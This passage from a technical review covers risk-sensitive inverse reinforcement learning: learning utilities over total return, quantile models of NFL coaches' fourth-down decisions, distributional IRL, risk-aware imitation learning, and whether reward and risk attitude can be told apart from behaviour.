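3. It solves the enlarged MDP to find the highest expected utility that anyone could have achieved.
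4. It subtracts the demonstrator's result from this maximum.

The algorithm adds up the gaps from all the environments and accepts the candidate if the sum is at most a threshold $\Delta$. If a recorded total falls between two grid points, step 2 splits its weight between them in proportion to how close it is to each. On a grid of tenths, for example, a total of 1.23 puts 70 per cent of its weight on 1.2 and 30 per cent on 1.3, which preserves the mean.

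In the choice between A and B, the gap is $1.40-1.35=0.05$ for a linear utility, about 0.037 for the risk-averse utility $\sqrt{2G}$, where $G$ is the total, and 0.0375 for the risk-seeking utility $G^2/2$. With a tolerance of $\Delta=0$, the algorithm rejects all three. With $\Delta=0.04$, it accepts the risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities but rejects the linear one. Some tolerance is necessary because people make mistakes and the estimates contain errors, but even a small tolerance can lead the algorithm to accept both risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities.

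### TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility that fits

TRACTOR-UL does not need a candidate. It starts from a guess and repeats these steps:

1. For each environment, it solves the enlarged MDP with the current utility and obtains a best policy.
2. It simulates this policy many times to see how often each total occurs.
3. It compares these frequencies with the demonstrator's. It lowers the utility of totals that the simulated policy reaches more often, and raises the utility of those that the demonstrator reaches more often.
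4. It replaces the result with the nearest function that is increasing, has a slope of at most $L$ and has the right values at 0 and $H$.

At the end it returns the average of the utilities along the way.

Suppose the algorithm starts from the linear utility in the choice between A and B. The best policy picks B and reaches a total of 1.5 with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrator. For totals of 1 and 2, the demonstrator's probabilities are higher by 0.2 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm raises $U(1)$ from 1 to 1.1 and lowers $U(1.5)$ from 1.5 to 1.35. It would also raise $U(2)$ to 2.05, but step 4 restores it to 2. Option A is now worth 1.315 and B 1.30, so the best policy picks A, as the demonstrator did. The two sets of frequencies then agree, and the utility stops changing.

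Unlike the likelihood methods in the previous sections, this search can't get stuck in a local optimum, because the gap that TRACTOR-UL reduces is a convex function of the utility. The gap is convex because each policy's expected utility is linear in $U$ and the best achievable value is the maximum over policies. The search may still end at different utilities from different starting points, since every member of the feasible set has a gap of zero.

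### What the sample bounds depend on

Lazzati and Metelli prove that CATY-UL classifies correctly, with high probability, every utility whose total gap differs from the threshold by more than a chosen error $\epsilon$. For one candidate utility and $N$ environments, it needs a number of recorded trajectories per environment that grows in proportion to $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. To guarantee correct answers for many utilities at once, the number grows with

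$$\frac{N^4H^4L^2}{\epsilon^4}.$$

Halving the permitted error requires 4 times as many trajectories for one utility and 16 times as many for a whole set of utilities. The number of environments matters because their errors add up. The number of states and actions does not affect how many trajectories the demonstrator must provide, since the learner needs only the distribution of the trajectories' total returns. But the number of simulated transitions grows in proportion to the number of actions. It also grows in proportion to the number of states, or to the square of the number of states when there are many utilities.

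TRACTOR-UL needs as much data as CATY-UL does for many utilities, and its number of search steps grows with the same expression. For one five-step environment with $L=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the expression equals 625 million, and the proof uses a grid of about 20 million totals. In practice, Lazzati and Metelli ran 70 steps. Their bounds are useful mainly for showing that the work grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In simulations with up to 1,000 states and 20 environments, adding environments increased the number of search steps needed, but adding states and actions did not, as the theory predicts.

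### The study of 15 lab members

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a five-step MDP. It has four levels and three actions, and each participant starts at the medium level. The payments, in euros, are as follows:

| Action | Low | Medium | High | Top | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 30 | 100 | 500 | None |
| Climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Up one level with probability 1/3 |
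| Cash in | 0 | 60 | 200 | 1,000 | Down one level with probability 1/5 |

The participants knew all these numbers. They stated which action they would choose in 33 situations, each defined by a level, a step and the amount already earned. Lazzati and Metelli filled in the choices for other situations from the nearest answers, and assumed that everyone would climb from the low level and cash in at the last step.

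Suppose a participant is at the high level with two steps left. Climbing and then cashing in earns 1,000 euros with probability 1/3 and 200 otherwise. Cashing in twice earns 400 with probability 4/5 and 260 otherwise. A risk-neutral person always climbs, because climbing earns about 467 euros on average, compared with 372 for cashing in twice. Someone who values totals by their logarithm cashes in if they have already earned 130 euros or less, and climbs if they have already earned 200 or more.

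Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on past winnings. This is some evidence against models that exclude such behaviour, but it is weak evidence about people in general. The participants were members of a research lab, which is an unusual sample, and they stated their choices without playing. The questions mentioned past winnings and varied them from one situation to the next, which may have prompted participants to treat them as relevant. No question appeared twice, so a participant who was inconsistent or nearly indifferent could look like someone who responds to past winnings. The count also doesn't show that a utility over total return explains why the answers changed.

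Lazzati and Metelli measured the percentage by which each participant's expected utility fell short of the best achievable. The average shortfall was 28 per cent for a linear utility, 13 per cent for a square root and 45 per cent for a square. They conclude that the square root, which is risk-averse, describes the participants better than a linear, risk-neutral utility.

However, much of this difference may come from the measure. A square root compresses differences between totals, so almost any policy looks closer to the best one. If a person earned 28 per cent less than the best policy, with both totals certain, the shortfall would be 28 per cent for the linear utility, 15 per cent for the square root and 48 per cent for the square. These figures are close to the reported averages, even though this example involves no risk. For three participants, all three utilities left a shortfall of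 only 1 per cent, so their choices could not show which utility fit best.

Each participant also answered eight standard questions about what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a given sure amount. A utility fitted to these answers should describe the person's risk attitude, but its average shortfall was 22 per cent, with individual shortfalls ranging from 0 to 76 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot carry their risk attitude over from a single decision to a series of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this particular task. If the first explanation is right, utility learning has a problem too, because a major reason to learn someone's utility is to predict their behaviour in other tasks.

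They ran TRACTOR-UL on one participant, chosen arbitrarily, whose final total was around 500 euros more often than it would be under the best policy for a square-root utility. A step size of 100 worked best, because with smaller step sizes, step 4 cancelled most of each change. The starting guess had little effect on the shape of the learned utility but did affect its level. One of the learned utilities fits the participant's choices but is hardly believable as a description of their preferences. It is flat between 1,000 and 3,000 euros, which, taken literally, implies that the participant would not care which amount in that range they won.

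### From decision trees to unknown rewards

Learning a utility from observed decisions under risk is a much older idea. *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) uses decision trees, which show every sequence of choices and chance events as branches. Each observed choice implies that the chosen branch has at least as high an expected utility as its alternatives, which gives a linear inequality like the one for options A and B. The paper then weights the utilities that satisfy these inequalities by their prior probability and draws random samples from them. This makes it possible to report how uncertain the learned utility is, whereas TRACTOR-UL returns a single utility.

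A decision tree of this kind has no rewards along the way, so the utility is defined on the final outcomes. That utility combines how much the person likes an outcome with how they feel about risk. Lazzati and Metelli can separate the two because they take the reward as given and apply the utility to the total reward.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a utility of this form in passing. Their example is an agent that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero otherwise. But their methods assume an ordinary discounted return.

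Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the utility together to future work. This is harder partly because a learner that does not know the rewards cannot calculate the demonstrator's past winnings, which are part of the enlarged state. It would have to record the whole history of states and actions instead.

Their later papers have not solved this problem. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2026) consider how to predict behaviour in new environments when many rewards explain the demonstrations, a question about rewards rather than risk. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) reproduce a demonstrator's distribution of returns without inferring a utility, and they still lack a practical algorithm when the reward is unknown.

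## What can be learned from quantiles and whole distributions of returns?

A demonstrator with a utility over the total return takes every possible total into account. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, assume a simpler demonstrator, who considers only one quantile of the distribution. The $\tau$-quantile of an uncertain reward is the smallest value $x$ for which the chance of getting $x$ or less is at least $\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$ it is the median, and at $\tau=0.1$ it is a poor result that the demonstrator will beat about nine times in ten. The demonstrator takes the action with the highest $\tau$-quantile, so a low $\tau$ means caution. The learner knows the rewards and infers $\tau$.

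### Fourth downs as a decision problem

The demonstrators are head coaches in the National Football League (NFL), the top American football league. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball 10 yards. If the first three fall short, the coach has three options for the fourth. The team can go for it and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ends. It can try a field goal, a kick worth three points, if it is close enough to the goalposts. Or it can punt, which gives the ball away but usually moves it far down the field. Analysts using statistical models have long recommended going for it more often than coaches do.

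Sandholtz and colleagues model the game as an MDP. The state records which team has the ball, the down, the field position in 10-yard bands and the yards still needed. A touchdown counts as 6.95 points, including the average value of the extra play that follows it, and a field goal counts as 3. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads at random to state $s'$, its value is

$$V(s,a)=r(s')+v(s'),$$

where $v(s')$ is the expected difference in points over the rest of a game between two average teams. The coach maximises the $\tau$-quantile of $V$. Events after the next state count only through their average, because Sandholtz and colleagues find it implausible that a coach applies the same quantile to every later play.

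For example, suppose that the team's position is worth 2.5 points after a success, −1.5 after a failure, and −0.3 after a punt. If the chance of success is $p$, the $\tau$-quantile of going for it is 2.5 when $\tau$ exceeds $1-p$, and −1.5 otherwise. The coach therefore goes for it only when $\tau>1-p$. If the coach punts when $p$ is 0.45 and 0.55, and goes for it when $p$ is 0.70, the punts imply that $\tau$ is at most 0.45, and the attempt implies that it is above 0.30. Any value in that range explains all three decisions.

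Real decisions rarely fit any $\tau$ perfectly. The learner therefore solves an inverse optimisation problem, choosing the quantile that disagrees with the smallest share of the $N$ observed decisions:

$$\hat\tau=\arg\min_{\tau}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big(a_j\ne a^*_\tau(s_j)\big).$$

Here $a_j$ is the coach's decision in state $s_j$, and $a^*_\tau(s_j)$ is the best decision for quantile $\tau$. Several quantiles often tie, and Sandholtz and colleagues then report the middle one. They repeat the calculation on 200 random resamples of the games to measure the uncertainty.

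The median is not a risk-neutral benchmark. In the example, a risk-neutral coach goes for it all three times, because going for it has the higher average value whenever $p$ exceeds 0.30. Only quantiles above 0.55 reproduce those choices. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore also fit quantiles to a risk-neutral policy and to the 4th Down Bot, a public model that recommends the option with the best chance of winning.

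### The coaches' estimated quantiles

The data are records of every play from the 2014 to 2022 seasons. Sandholtz and colleagues estimate one quantile for each half of the field, and these two quantiles reproduce about 85 per cent of the decisions. The researchers could not usefully add a third region. Because there are only three possible actions, three regions can fit the decisions as well as a separate quantile for each of the 99 fourth-down states, and many ways of dividing the states fit equally well.

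The coaches' quantiles are lower than the bot's in almost every situation. The gap is widest when a team is in its own half and likely to lose. No coach has a median estimate above the risk-neutral one in their own half. Coaches accept more risk in the opponent's half, where about half of them look risk-seeking when their chance of winning is below 20 per cent. Teams with chances that low also take far more risk in the last quarter than earlier, while teams with better chances take about the same risk throughout. Risk tolerance rose over the nine seasons, mostly in the opponent's half.

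Coaches with higher quantiles gained more points on fourth down, even after adjusting for team strength. A quantile higher by 0.1 was associated with about 0.08 more points per decision, but differences in quantile explained only about 5 per cent of the variation.

### Other explanations for the caution

The estimates depend on fixed values for points and field positions, and on league-wide chances of success. A coach with a weak offence may punt because the team is less likely than average to succeed, and the model will count this as caution.

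The estimated chances of success may also be too high. Teams that expect to succeed go for it more often, so their results overstate what an average team would achieve. Sandholtz and colleagues partly correct for this by adding third-down plays. Rounding creates a similar problem, because the records list both 2 inches and 71 inches as one yard to go. Both errors make going for it look too attractive, so coaches look too cautious.

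The difference between the two halves of the field is even harder to interpret, because the bot shows it too. The bot has the same objective everywhere, so a change in risk preference cannot explain the difference in its decisions. Sandholtz and colleagues suggest selection bias and the bot's complicated statistical model as reasons.

Using a quantile may also lower the estimate of $\tau$ in a team's own half. In the example above, a coach with $\tau=0.4$ goes for it whenever $p$ exceeds 0.6, and would do the same if failure lost 15 points instead of 1.5. A coach who cares about the size of a loss will go for it less often where failure loses more points, and the model can represent this only with a lower $\tau$. Failure usually loses more points in a team's own half, because the opponent takes over close to scoring. CVaR would respond to the size of the loss, but Sandholtz and colleagues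 chose the quantile for its simplicity and did not compare the two.

A simpler explanation for the boldness of losing teams is that a coach who is far behind near the end needs to win, and losing by more points matters little. Gambles that lower the expected number of points can then raise the chance of winning. In a model with rewards in points, these gambles will look like a taste for risk. Sandholtz and colleagues concede that a coach's true objective probably mixes points, winning, conformity and other things.

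### Learning a distribution of rewards

The football study takes the rewards as given and infers the attitude to risk. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse. In their model the reward is random, so the same action in the same state may give a reward of 0 one day and 2 the next. The learner tries to infer the whole distribution of rewards for each state and action. Comparing mean returns is not enough, because reward distributions with the same mean get the same score.

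Wu and colleagues instead compare distributions of returns by first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it has no greater chance of falling below that threshold. Nobody with an increasing utility over returns would then prefer the other distribution, whatever their attitude to risk. The learner looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns come as close as possible to dominating those of the learner's current policy. It measures how far they fall short by

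$$\int_0^1\big[F^{-1}_{\pi}(v)-F^{-1}_{E}(v)\big]_+\,dv,$$

where $F^{-1}_{\pi}(v)$ and $F^{-1}_{E}(v)$ are the $v$-quantiles of the learner's and the demonstrator's returns, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

The first section described a choice between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2. If the demonstrator accepts the sure cost and the learner's current policy gambles, the loss is $0.8\times4=3.2$, because the gamble is better by 4 in the best 80 per cent of cases. The worst 20 per cent of cases, where the gamble is worse, add nothing. The loss is positive even though these are the true costs, because a cautious choice does not usually dominate the alternative.

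The learner can close this gap by changing either the policy or the rewards. It repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the quantiles of its own return for each state and action under the current reward distributions.
2. It changes its policy to raise a distortion risk measure of the return, plus a bonus for randomness.
3. It changes the reward distributions to reduce the dominance loss, while keeping them close to a prior distribution.

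If the risk measure in step 2 is CVaR at level 0.4, the policy in the example also takes the cost of 4, and the loss is zero under the true costs. If the risk measure is the mean, the policy takes the gamble, and the learner has to distort the rewards until the policy no longer does so.

In Wu and colleagues' method, the user chooses this risk measure before training (CVaR at level 0.05 in the main experiments), and it stays fixed throughout each run. The method therefore learns rewards for a given risk attitude, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work. Their theorem guarantees that the search approaches a point where small changes to the reward parameters no longer help, but they do not claim that the rewards at that point are the only ones that fit.

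### Tests on a grid, mice and simulated robots

The first test is a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, one with a reliable reward and the other with a variable reward (mean 1, variance 1). A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The learner found both goals and identified the variable one, while a Bayesian method that matches only means did not detect the variance. However, the choices alone cannot establish that the reward varies, because an agent would also avoid a goal with a smaller but reliable reward. The learner can distinguish these two explanations only by assuming risk aversion and relying on its prior.

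The second test uses recordings of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. Wu and colleagues divided the behaviour into ten types of movement, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences. They then compared these rewards with measurements of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in the brain. The correlation between the mean rewards and the mean dopamine levels was about 0.3, so the inferred means account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation. Although the learner never saw the dopamine measurements, its distributions resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than the Bayesian method's did. But the recordings do not show that mice judge their options by the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

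In the third test, simulated robots occasionally receive large penalties. HalfCheetah, a running robot, for example, loses 70 points with probability 0.1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. The demonstrators were programs that Wu and colleagues trained to maximise CVaR, and each provided 10 trajectories. On HalfCheetah, the learner scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator, 2,828 for plain copying of actions, and 1,259 and 826 for two risk-neutral IRL methods. On a hopping robot, it scored 886, compared with 892 for the demonstrator and 346 for plain copying.

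These results come from a learner with the right kind of risk measure, but Wu and colleagues also tried other measures on HalfCheetah. The learner scored 3,384 with CVaR at level 0.5, 2,851 with CVaR at level 0.9 (which is close to risk-neutral), and 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. The user therefore needs to know roughly how cautious the demonstrator is, but not the exact level. The same comparison lists a score of 3,540 for CVaR at level 0.05. That is the demonstrator's score in the main results, so one of the two tables probably contains an error, though the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

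### Why copying the average can miss the tails

Someone who only wants a program to behave like the demonstrator may not need to infer any preferences. The best-known method for this is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. A neural network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the program's, and the program trains until the network can no longer tell them apart. At that point the program takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, so the two have the same mean return under any reward function.

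A demonstrator and a copy that chooses each action equally often can still have very different distributions of returns. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the demonstrator first receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The demonstrator takes the rewarded action only after a 0, so its total is always 1 and it chooses each action half the time. A copy that ignores the past also chooses each action half the time, but its total is 0 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. The means are equal, but the average over the worst quarter of cases is 1 for the demonstrator and 0 for the copy. This demonstrator is artificial, since always taking the rewarded action would give a total of 1 or 2. But the same mismatch can arise whenever a demonstrator's choices depend on past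 rewards.

Small errors in copying can also have large effects on the tail. Suppose a copy matches the demonstrator except in the worst 5 per cent of cases, where its cost is 20 higher. Its mean cost is then higher by only 1, but its CVaR at level 0.05 is higher by 20. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove more generally that the gap in CVaR at level $\alpha$ can be $\delta/\alpha$ or more even when the learner's frequencies of states and actions are within a distance $\delta$ of the demonstrator's.

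### Adding the tail to the target

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found such tails in practice. In several simulated robot tasks, their programs trained with GAIL had high-cost failures more often than the demonstrators. Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds the CVaR of the learner's cost to what GAIL minimises. For a simulated humanoid, the mean cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs was −4,591 for the demonstrator, −1,299 for GAIL and −4,640 for RAIL, where lower is better. Each figure is the mean of only five runs out of 50.

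RAIL makes the learner cautious whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk, as Santara and colleagues state. For a hopping robot, the learner's worst runs had an average cost of −3,728, which is better than the demonstrator's −2,675. That may be good for safety, but the learner no longer has the demonstrator's risk profile.

Lacotte and colleagues compare the tails of the learner's and the demonstrator's cost distributions. Their learner minimises its mean cost on the condition that its CVaR, at a level the user sets, is no worse than the demonstrator's. Since the true cost is unknown, the learner trains against whichever cost function makes it look worst relative to the demonstrator. They also report that GAIL did not perform as badly in their experiments as Santara and colleagues had found. They point out that the earlier robot tasks had no randomness apart from the policy's own, so they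 added noise to theirs.

In one task the learner balances a pole on a cart, and some pushes at random have the wrong strength. With 100 demonstrations, the average results over the last 100 policies of each run were:

| | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −333 | −294 |
| GAIL | −296 | −109 |
| RAIL | −315 | −163 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | −319 | −208 |

GAIL came within about 11 per cent of the demonstrator's mean but achieved little more than a third of its CVaR. Risk-sensitive GAIL closed about half of the gap in CVaR. In a second task, swinging up a pendulum, no method came close to the demonstrator. In the two robot tasks, risk-sensitive GAIL and RAIL performed too similarly to tell apart. Lacotte and colleagues do find statistically significant advantages when they average only the ten best policies of each run, but they pick those policies using the true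 costs, which a real imitator would not know.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

Lazzati and Metelli object that these methods match only the mean and one level of CVaR, and produce policies that ignore past rewards. They instead match the entire distribution of returns. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles. Unlike the dominance loss, it counts gaps in both directions. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the means differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the CVaRs at every level $\alpha$ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$.

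Their learner knows the reward function, so it can keep track of rounded past winnings, as in their work on utilities. They prove that a policy based on the state, the step and past winnings can always reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of returns, apart from the error due to rounding. They give two algorithms:

- **RS-BC** does not need the transition probabilities. It counts how often the demonstrator chose each action in a given state, at a given step, with given past winnings, and copies those frequencies.
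- **RS-KT** knows the transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of returns from the record, and then solves a linear program for the policy that comes closest to it.

RS-KT only has to estimate a distribution of returns, so the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the number of states or actions. RS-BC needs demonstrations from each relevant situation.

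Lazzati and Metelli tested RS-BC and RS-KT on random MDPs with simulated demonstrators. In small problems with 10,000 demonstrations, the average distance was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.011 for RS-KT. It was 0.068 for two standard methods that ignore past winnings, and more data barely reduced it. When the demonstrators themselves ignored past winnings, ordinary copying of actions did slightly better than either new algorithm. In problems with 300 states, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT there because the linear program would have been slow, but the estimated distribution it would start from had an error of only 0.008.

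### Predicting choices in a new task

A distribution of returns depends on both the demonstrator's preferences and the options they had, so a distribution copied perfectly from one task can be wrong for the next. Suppose the demonstrator who uses CVaR at level 0.4 always pays the sure cost of 4, and then the probability of the gamble's bad outcome falls tenfold to 0.02. The gamble's CVaR falls from 5 to 0.5, so the demonstrator now gambles. A program that aims to reproduce the old distribution will still pay 4, and its measured error will be zero because it matches that distribution exactly.

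A learner that infers preferences can do better, although one observed choice does not identify the demonstrator's exact CVaR level. As the first section showed, the original payment implies a level below 0.5 if the learner knows the costs. In the new task, demonstrators with a level above 0.05 will gamble and the rest will still pay. The learner can therefore make its prediction conditional on whether the level is above 0.05, and further observations can narrow the range of possible levels.

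Copying the demonstrators has advantages if the task stays the same. It avoids having to decide whether caution comes from the reward or from the risk attitude, and Lazzati and Metelli note that their own utility-learning method imitates poorly when all the demonstrations come from one environment. But copying cannot be used to predict behavior under changed conditions. An analyst could use a fitted quantile, but not a table of past decisions, to predict how coaches would respond if kickers became more accurate. The prediction would still require $\tau$ to stay the same, and the estimates of coaches' $\tau$ changed with field position, the state of the game and the season.

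## Can reward and risk attitude be told apart from behaviour alone?

Most risk-sensitive methods assume either the reward or the risk attitude is known and infer the other, because a stronger dislike of an outcome and a stronger dislike of risk can affect behaviour in exactly the same way.

Suppose an accident happens with probability $p$ and costs 10, and a demonstrator can pay a sure cost to avoid the risk. This demonstrator is cautious and judges costs by CVaR at level 0.4. As long as $p$ is at most 0.4, the worst 40 per cent of cases include every accident, so the gamble scores

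$$\frac{10p}{0.4}=25p.$$

A risk-neutral demonstrator for whom the accident has a higher cost, 25, also scores the gamble at $25p$. At $p=0.2$, both demonstrators score it at 5, so both will accept a sure cost of 4 to avoid the gamble and neither will accept 6. A learner that watches thousands of these choices can estimate the figure of 25 very precisely, but it still can't tell whether that figure comes from a cost of 25 or from a cost of 10 and a dislike of risk.

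The two demonstrators differ at higher probabilities. At $p=0.6$, accidents make up all of the worst 40 per cent of outcomes, so the cautious demonstrator assigns the gamble a cost of 10, while the risk-neutral one assigns it 15. If the sure cost is 12, the cautious demonstrator gambles and the risk-neutral one accepts the sure cost.

Many other demonstrators also fit the low-probability choices. With an accident cost of $c$ and CVaR at level $\alpha$, the gamble scores $cp/\alpha$ whenever $p$ is at most $\alpha$. A cost of 20 at level 0.8 therefore gives the same choices up to $p=0.4$, and a cost of 5 at level 0.2 gives them up to $p=0.2$. This is a problem because the accidents people take most care to avoid are usually rare, so a record of ordinary behaviour will probably contain many choices at low probabilities, where the explanations predict the same choices, and few at high ones.

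The agreement also depends on the no-accident outcome costing nothing. If that outcome costs 4 and $p$ is 0.3, the cautious demonstrator scores the gamble at 8.5 and the risk-neutral one at 10.3. Given the alternative of a sure cost of 9, the cautious demonstrator would then take the gamble and the risk-neutral one would take the sure cost.

### Reward is ambiguous even without risk

Several rewards would usually produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability. In the simplest case, the rewards differ only in scale, since doubling every reward does not change which action is best. Under the Boltzmann model, doubling the rewards makes mistakes rarer, but halving $\beta$ cancels the effect.

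Another ambiguity is shaping. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the learner can replace the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 in one state, B, and zero elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Every action in B then earns 10 more, and every action that leads there from another state for certain earns 9 less. The extra 10 is worth 9 one step earlier, so the two changes cancel and B is no more attractive than before. Kang sets out a result, which the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published in 2002, that shaping is the only ambiguity under the Boltzmann model if the transition probabilities, the discount factor and $\beta$ are fixed.

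This ambiguity remains when the demonstrator is risk-sensitive. Under a nested coherent risk measure, the cancellation still works if the learner subtracts the bonus of the actual next state instead of the average bonus. Under a utility over total return, shaping changes every total by the same amount, provided that $\Phi$ is zero at the end. The learner can then shift the utility function by that amount without changing the demonstrator's choices.

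Risk attitude adds another ambiguity. If the whole reward arrives at the end, behaviour depends only on $U(r)$, the demonstrator's utility for that reward. For example, a risk-averse demonstrator whose reward is the money they win, and whose utility is the square root of that reward, behaves exactly like a risk-neutral demonstrator whose reward is the square root of the money. When rewards accumulate over several steps, fewer pairs of reward and utility functions fit the behaviour, because the learner must also account for how the demonstrator adds the rewards up.

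Econometricians usually deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this action the anchor. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the model specifies its cost in advance. The learner can then work out the other rewards. It infers the difference between two actions' $Q$ values from their relative frequency, then uses the anchor's known reward to turn these differences into levels. In the accident example, the sure cost is the anchor, and without it the learner could not even estimate the figure of 25.

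Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that excludes no preferences, which is true within one environment. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards differ from the true ones by a shaping term that cancels only under the original transition probabilities. The learner can then mispredict behaviour in an environment with different transition probabilities.

Adversarial IRL (2017) trains a classifier much as GAIL does and tries to separate the reward from shaping without an anchor. According to Kang, it recovers the reward only under strict conditions, including deterministic transitions and a reward that depends on the state alone. But a utility over returns has no effect on behaviour in a deterministic environment, so a risk attitude can be detected only where there is randomness, which violates one of those conditions.

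### Curvature against probability weighting

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, treat both the cost function $C$ and the risk measure as unknown. They assume a distortion risk measure. If $x_0,x_1,\dots$ are the possible outcomes from least to most costly, the demonstrator's score is

$$\sum_k w_k\,C(x_k),\qquad w_k=\int_{P_{k-1}}^{P_k}\sigma(u)\,du.$$

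Here $P_k$ is the probability of $x_k$ or a less costly outcome, with $P_{-1}=0$. The function $\sigma$ never decreases, so the same probability gets at least as much weight on a worse outcome as on a better one. For CVaR at level 0.4, $\sigma$ is 0 up to 0.6 and 2.5 above it.

This formula has the same form as rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice that economist John Quiggin published in 1982. It multiplies each outcome's value by a weight that depends on the outcome's rank. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of it as rational, under the name risk-weighted expected utility. In her account, the value function represents how much someone cares about each outcome, and the weights represent how they trade off better possibilities against worse ones. A curve that turns money into felt value would then be part of the reward. Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as given and apply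 a utility to it, so if that reward were money, they would count the same curve as risk attitude.

Whatever the labels, curvature and weighting compete to explain the same choices. Suppose someone pays a sure cost of 4 to avoid a 0.2 chance of losing 10. If losing nothing scores zero, the learner can conclude that

$$w\times C(10)\ge C(4),$$

where $w$ is the weight on the bad outcome. The demonstrator may have linear costs and a weight of 0.4. They may instead use the true probability of 0.2 and find a loss of 10 five times as bad as a loss of 4. Or they may have a weight of 0.3 and find it three and a third times as bad.

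More choices of the same kind may not separate reward from risk attitude. For example, one demonstrator may have linear costs and weights $w(p)$, while another squares both the costs and the weights. To avoid a gamble that costs $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, the linear demonstrator will accept a sure cost of up to $w(p)\,x$. The other scores the gamble at $w(p)^2x^2$ and a sure cost $c$ at $c^2$, so they have the same limit. In Quiggin's theory, the two agree on these gambles for every stake and probability. They can disagree when the better outcome also has a cost. If $w(p)$ is 0.5 and the gamble costs 10 with probability $p$ and 4 otherwise, the linear demonstrator will accept a sure cost of up to 7, and the other only about 6.1.

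Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about the number of outcomes. If $C$ takes only two values, every demonstrator in their model chooses the action with the lowest probability of the higher cost, so an observer can learn nothing else from the demonstrator's behaviour. They prove that with at least three outcomes, any two demonstrators who differ in cost function, risk measure or both will choose differently under some set of probabilities. They prove the same for decisions that continue indefinitely, where demonstrators may also differ in discount factor.

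These theorems require every outcome to have a different cost, the costs to run from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ to have an upper limit. Scaling the costs to this range loses no generality, because adding a constant to every cost or changing the unit does not affect how a coherent risk measure ranks the options. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the learner has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, and that the learner chooses the probabilities the demonstrator faces. Their result covers unknown costs, unlike Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem for risk envelopes. However, it applies to a well-designed experiment, so it does not imply that a record of everyday behaviour is enough to separate cost from risk attitude.

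### When a wrong belief looks like caution

Both arguments assume that the demonstrator knows the probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a more ambitious goal in econometrics, which is to infer reward, discount factor and beliefs together from people's choices.

Mistaken beliefs complicate the accident example. A risk-neutral demonstrator for whom the accident costs 10 might think it is two and a half times as likely as it really is. This demonstrator also scores the gamble at $25p$ for probabilities up to 0.4. At $p=0.6$ their estimate can't go above 1, so they think the accident is certain and score the gamble at 10, the same as the cautious demonstrator. The sure cost of 12 therefore distinguishes the cautious demonstrator from the one with the higher accident cost, but not from the one with the mistaken belief.

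Suppose an accident reduces the reward by $c$, and the demonstrator multiplies its probability by $b$ and uses CVaR at level $\alpha$. When that probability is low, the learner can estimate only $cb/\alpha$ from the demonstrator's choices, not each of the three unknowns separately.

Risk envelopes have the same problem. As the first section showed, an upper limit of 0.5 on the chance of an accident can come from caution, a wrong belief, or both, for example, when someone wrongly believes that the chance is 0.3 and uses CVaR at level 0.6.

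The explanations make different predictions if someone tells the demonstrator the true probability. A person with a mistaken belief should then start to gamble, but a risk-averse person who already knew the probability should not.

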